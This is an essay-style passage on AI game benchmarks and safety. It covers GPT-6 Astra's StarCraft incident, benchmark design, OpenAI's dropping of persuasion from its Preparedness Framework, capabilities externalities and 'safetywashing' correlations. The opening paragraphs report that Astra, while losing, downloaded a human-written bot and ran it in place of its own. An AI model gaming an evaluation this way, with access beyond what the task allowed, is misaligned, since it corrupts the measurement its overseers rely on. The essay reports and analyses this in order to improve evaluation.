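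On 2 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Claude and a human-written bot called Pluto. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), which quotes Kotaku, the model downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-written bots, and ran it in place of its own. The organiser then restored Astra's earlier code and let the model continue.

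IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate over whether Astra was cheating, solving a problem or pursuing its objective in an unexpected way. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, calls the swap cheating and attributes it to frustration. The frustration is a guess, since the swap is evidence only of what the model did. Whatever the motive, Stardust's wins would not have measured how well Astra can write a bot, which is the purpose of the contest.

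The effect on the score could have been large. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports that in a later round, Astra's own bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. A copy of Stardust should win about half its games against the original. Anyone looking only at win rates would have concluded that Astra had become much better at programming. If OpenAI had been training the model on wins alone, the training would have rewarded the download.

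Reports of what happened next don't quite match. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that a few hours after the rollback, the organiser wrote that Astra could now beat bots in the top category. According to Slashdot, he asked online two days later whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and answered that it couldn't. The two messages may refer to different opponents.

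The October 15 version of the benchmark still scores models on win rate alone, but McPheeters gives them no internet access and keeps a record of how each one spent its hour. This protects the measurement of programming skill but removes the chance to see which models would take a forbidden shortcut. An organiser interested in alignment could leave a harmless shortcut in place, clearly forbid it, and publish how often each model takes it.

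### Withholding code and dropping a category

Researchers have occasionally limited what they release because of possible misuse. Scientific American reported in 2019 that Carnegie Mellon and Facebook would publish pseudocode describing each step of the poker program Pluribus, but not the code itself. They expected the code to help spread superhuman poker programs, which could badly disrupt online poker. Online players can't see their opponents, so a bot could easily take money from people who believed they were playing another person.

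Pluribus needed so little computing that the cost would not have stopped anyone from reproducing it. The main obstacle was the skill needed to write the program. Withholding the code could still hinder a casual poker cheat who lacked that skill, but a company or an army could pay programmers to work from the published description.

OpenAI made a different kind of decision when it chose to measure persuasion before releasing models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons and models' autonomy. OpenAI promised not to release a model that it still rated above "medium" in any of these areas after adding safeguards, so a high enough rating on persuasion could have held up a release.

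In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Under the revised framework, it would track a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because fraud and propaganda tend to do their damage gradually, through many small cases, even though the total could be large.

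OpenAI made this decision before the experiments in which ordinary AI models out-argued champion debaters. The company doesn't seem to have made persuasion more prominent since then, as the comparison tables it published with GPT-6 Astra include no persuasion test.

### Counting side effects on capabilities

Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such gains "capabilities externalities". They don't regard the gains as bad in themselves, since a more capable model may avoid accidents, though it could also do more damage. They want safety researchers to measure both how far a method advances its safety goal and how far it raises general ability. To measure general ability, they suggest metrics such as scores in Atari games.

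Training a model on games can also change its abilities outside the games, as the reasoning gains in *SPIRAL* showed. A team that trains a model to catch liars in Werewolf should therefore report any change in the model's general reasoning and in how well it lies.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers and filled it in for one of their own projects, Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures. People marked actions in the games' source code as good or bad, much as Pan and colleagues later labelled scenes for MACHIAVELLI. The games largely overlapped with an existing collection, so the project added few new places to train raw ability. But the researchers disclosed that they had modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, so that they could finish their experiments in a reasonable time. They judged this a minor contribution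 because other tools offered similar speed.

The disclosure is useful, but the people who fill in such a form usually want their project to go ahead. They can also more easily notice faster software than an idea that someone else might take from their work.

### When a capability test passes for a safety test

Weighing safety when choosing a benchmark also gives labs a reason to present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing." To find out which safety tests make this easy, they combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety test.

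| Test | What a high score is supposed to mean | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | +0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI (violations) | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
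| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that about half of the safety tests it examined mostly tracked general ability. A lab can improve its results on those tests by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety.

The calculation is simple enough for any organiser. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

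1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*³ − *n*).

Eight models have ratings for both Werewolf and poker in Game Arena. The squared differences between their ranks in the two games add up to 66, so the rank correlation is 1 − 396/504, or about 0.21. The two games evidently reward different things, although eight models are too few for a precise figure.

A lab could use Werewolf for safetywashing if it measured how well models catch liars, but not if it measured their inability to lie. Mirakhor found that larger models were better at detection in Among Us without special training. If the same is true of Werewolf, a lab that advertises its model's skill at catching liars may only be showing that the model is bigger. Skill at lying is more like the dangerous knowledge in WMDP, because a lab that scored models on their *inability* to lie could not raise the score just by making them more capable.

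Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety test publish its correlation with general ability. They doubt that good intentions are enough, because researchers have ignored earlier norms about how to use a test once the test became popular. Organisers of game benchmarks can easily follow this recommendation. McPheeters already reports that StarSkirmish scores have a rank correlation of only 0.26 with a broad index of AI ability across nine models, but still track results on olympiad programming problems. He suggests that labs may have tuned their models for the best-known tests, which would be the most direct kind of steering.

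### Would restraint change anything?

The five questions depend on people being able to foresee what a benchmark will do, and Ren and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they can. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both belong to research on machine ethics, yet models with greater general ability tend to score better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues conclude that checking what a test measures is better than relying on plausible arguments about it.

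Poker illustrates the problem. A cautious funder in 2017 would have worried about bluffing and online cheating. But poker's most important legacy may have been Brown's conviction that AI should think for longer, which helps with every task, including harmful ones. None of the five questions would have led the funder to consider that.

A lab could replace some of the guesswork with a pilot, in which it trains a small model on the game and tests its honesty, persuasiveness and general reasoning before and after, as in the experiment with werewolves and villagers described earlier. This would detect a direct effect on the model, but not an idea that a researcher takes to another company years later. The answers to the questions should therefore count for more when the concern is training than when it is the general direction of research.

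Another objection is that restraint by one lab may only help its rivals. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a similar argument, that a well-meaning group must build powerful AI first. They doubt that any group could reliably hold such a lead, and argue that even if one could, racing ahead would not necessarily reduce risks more than putting extra resources into safety research. They also point out that many others are already advancing general capabilities, so safety researchers can study the results without advancing capabilities themselves.

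The objection is weaker when an organiser or funder makes the decision. Google chose the rules and scoring for Game Arena's Werewolf and then rated models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A separate public ranking for detection would have changed what all these companies were competing for. A lab that quietly declines to train on Werewolf doesn't influence the others in this way.

Critics can also reply that abilities grow whether or not anyone measures them, as persuasion did while labs were competing on other skills. If organisers dropped every game that rewards deception, models would probably still get better at deceiving, and outsiders would know less about how good they had become.

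That is a good argument for continuing to test, but testing doesn't require a leaderboard with the best liar at the top. A lab could run the werewolf side privately, or an organiser could publish the results as a measure of danger and rank models publicly on detection. Even then, the score won't restrain a company unless it has said in advance what it will do when a model scores too high. OpenAI's persuasion games were tied to a release decision in this way until April 2025.
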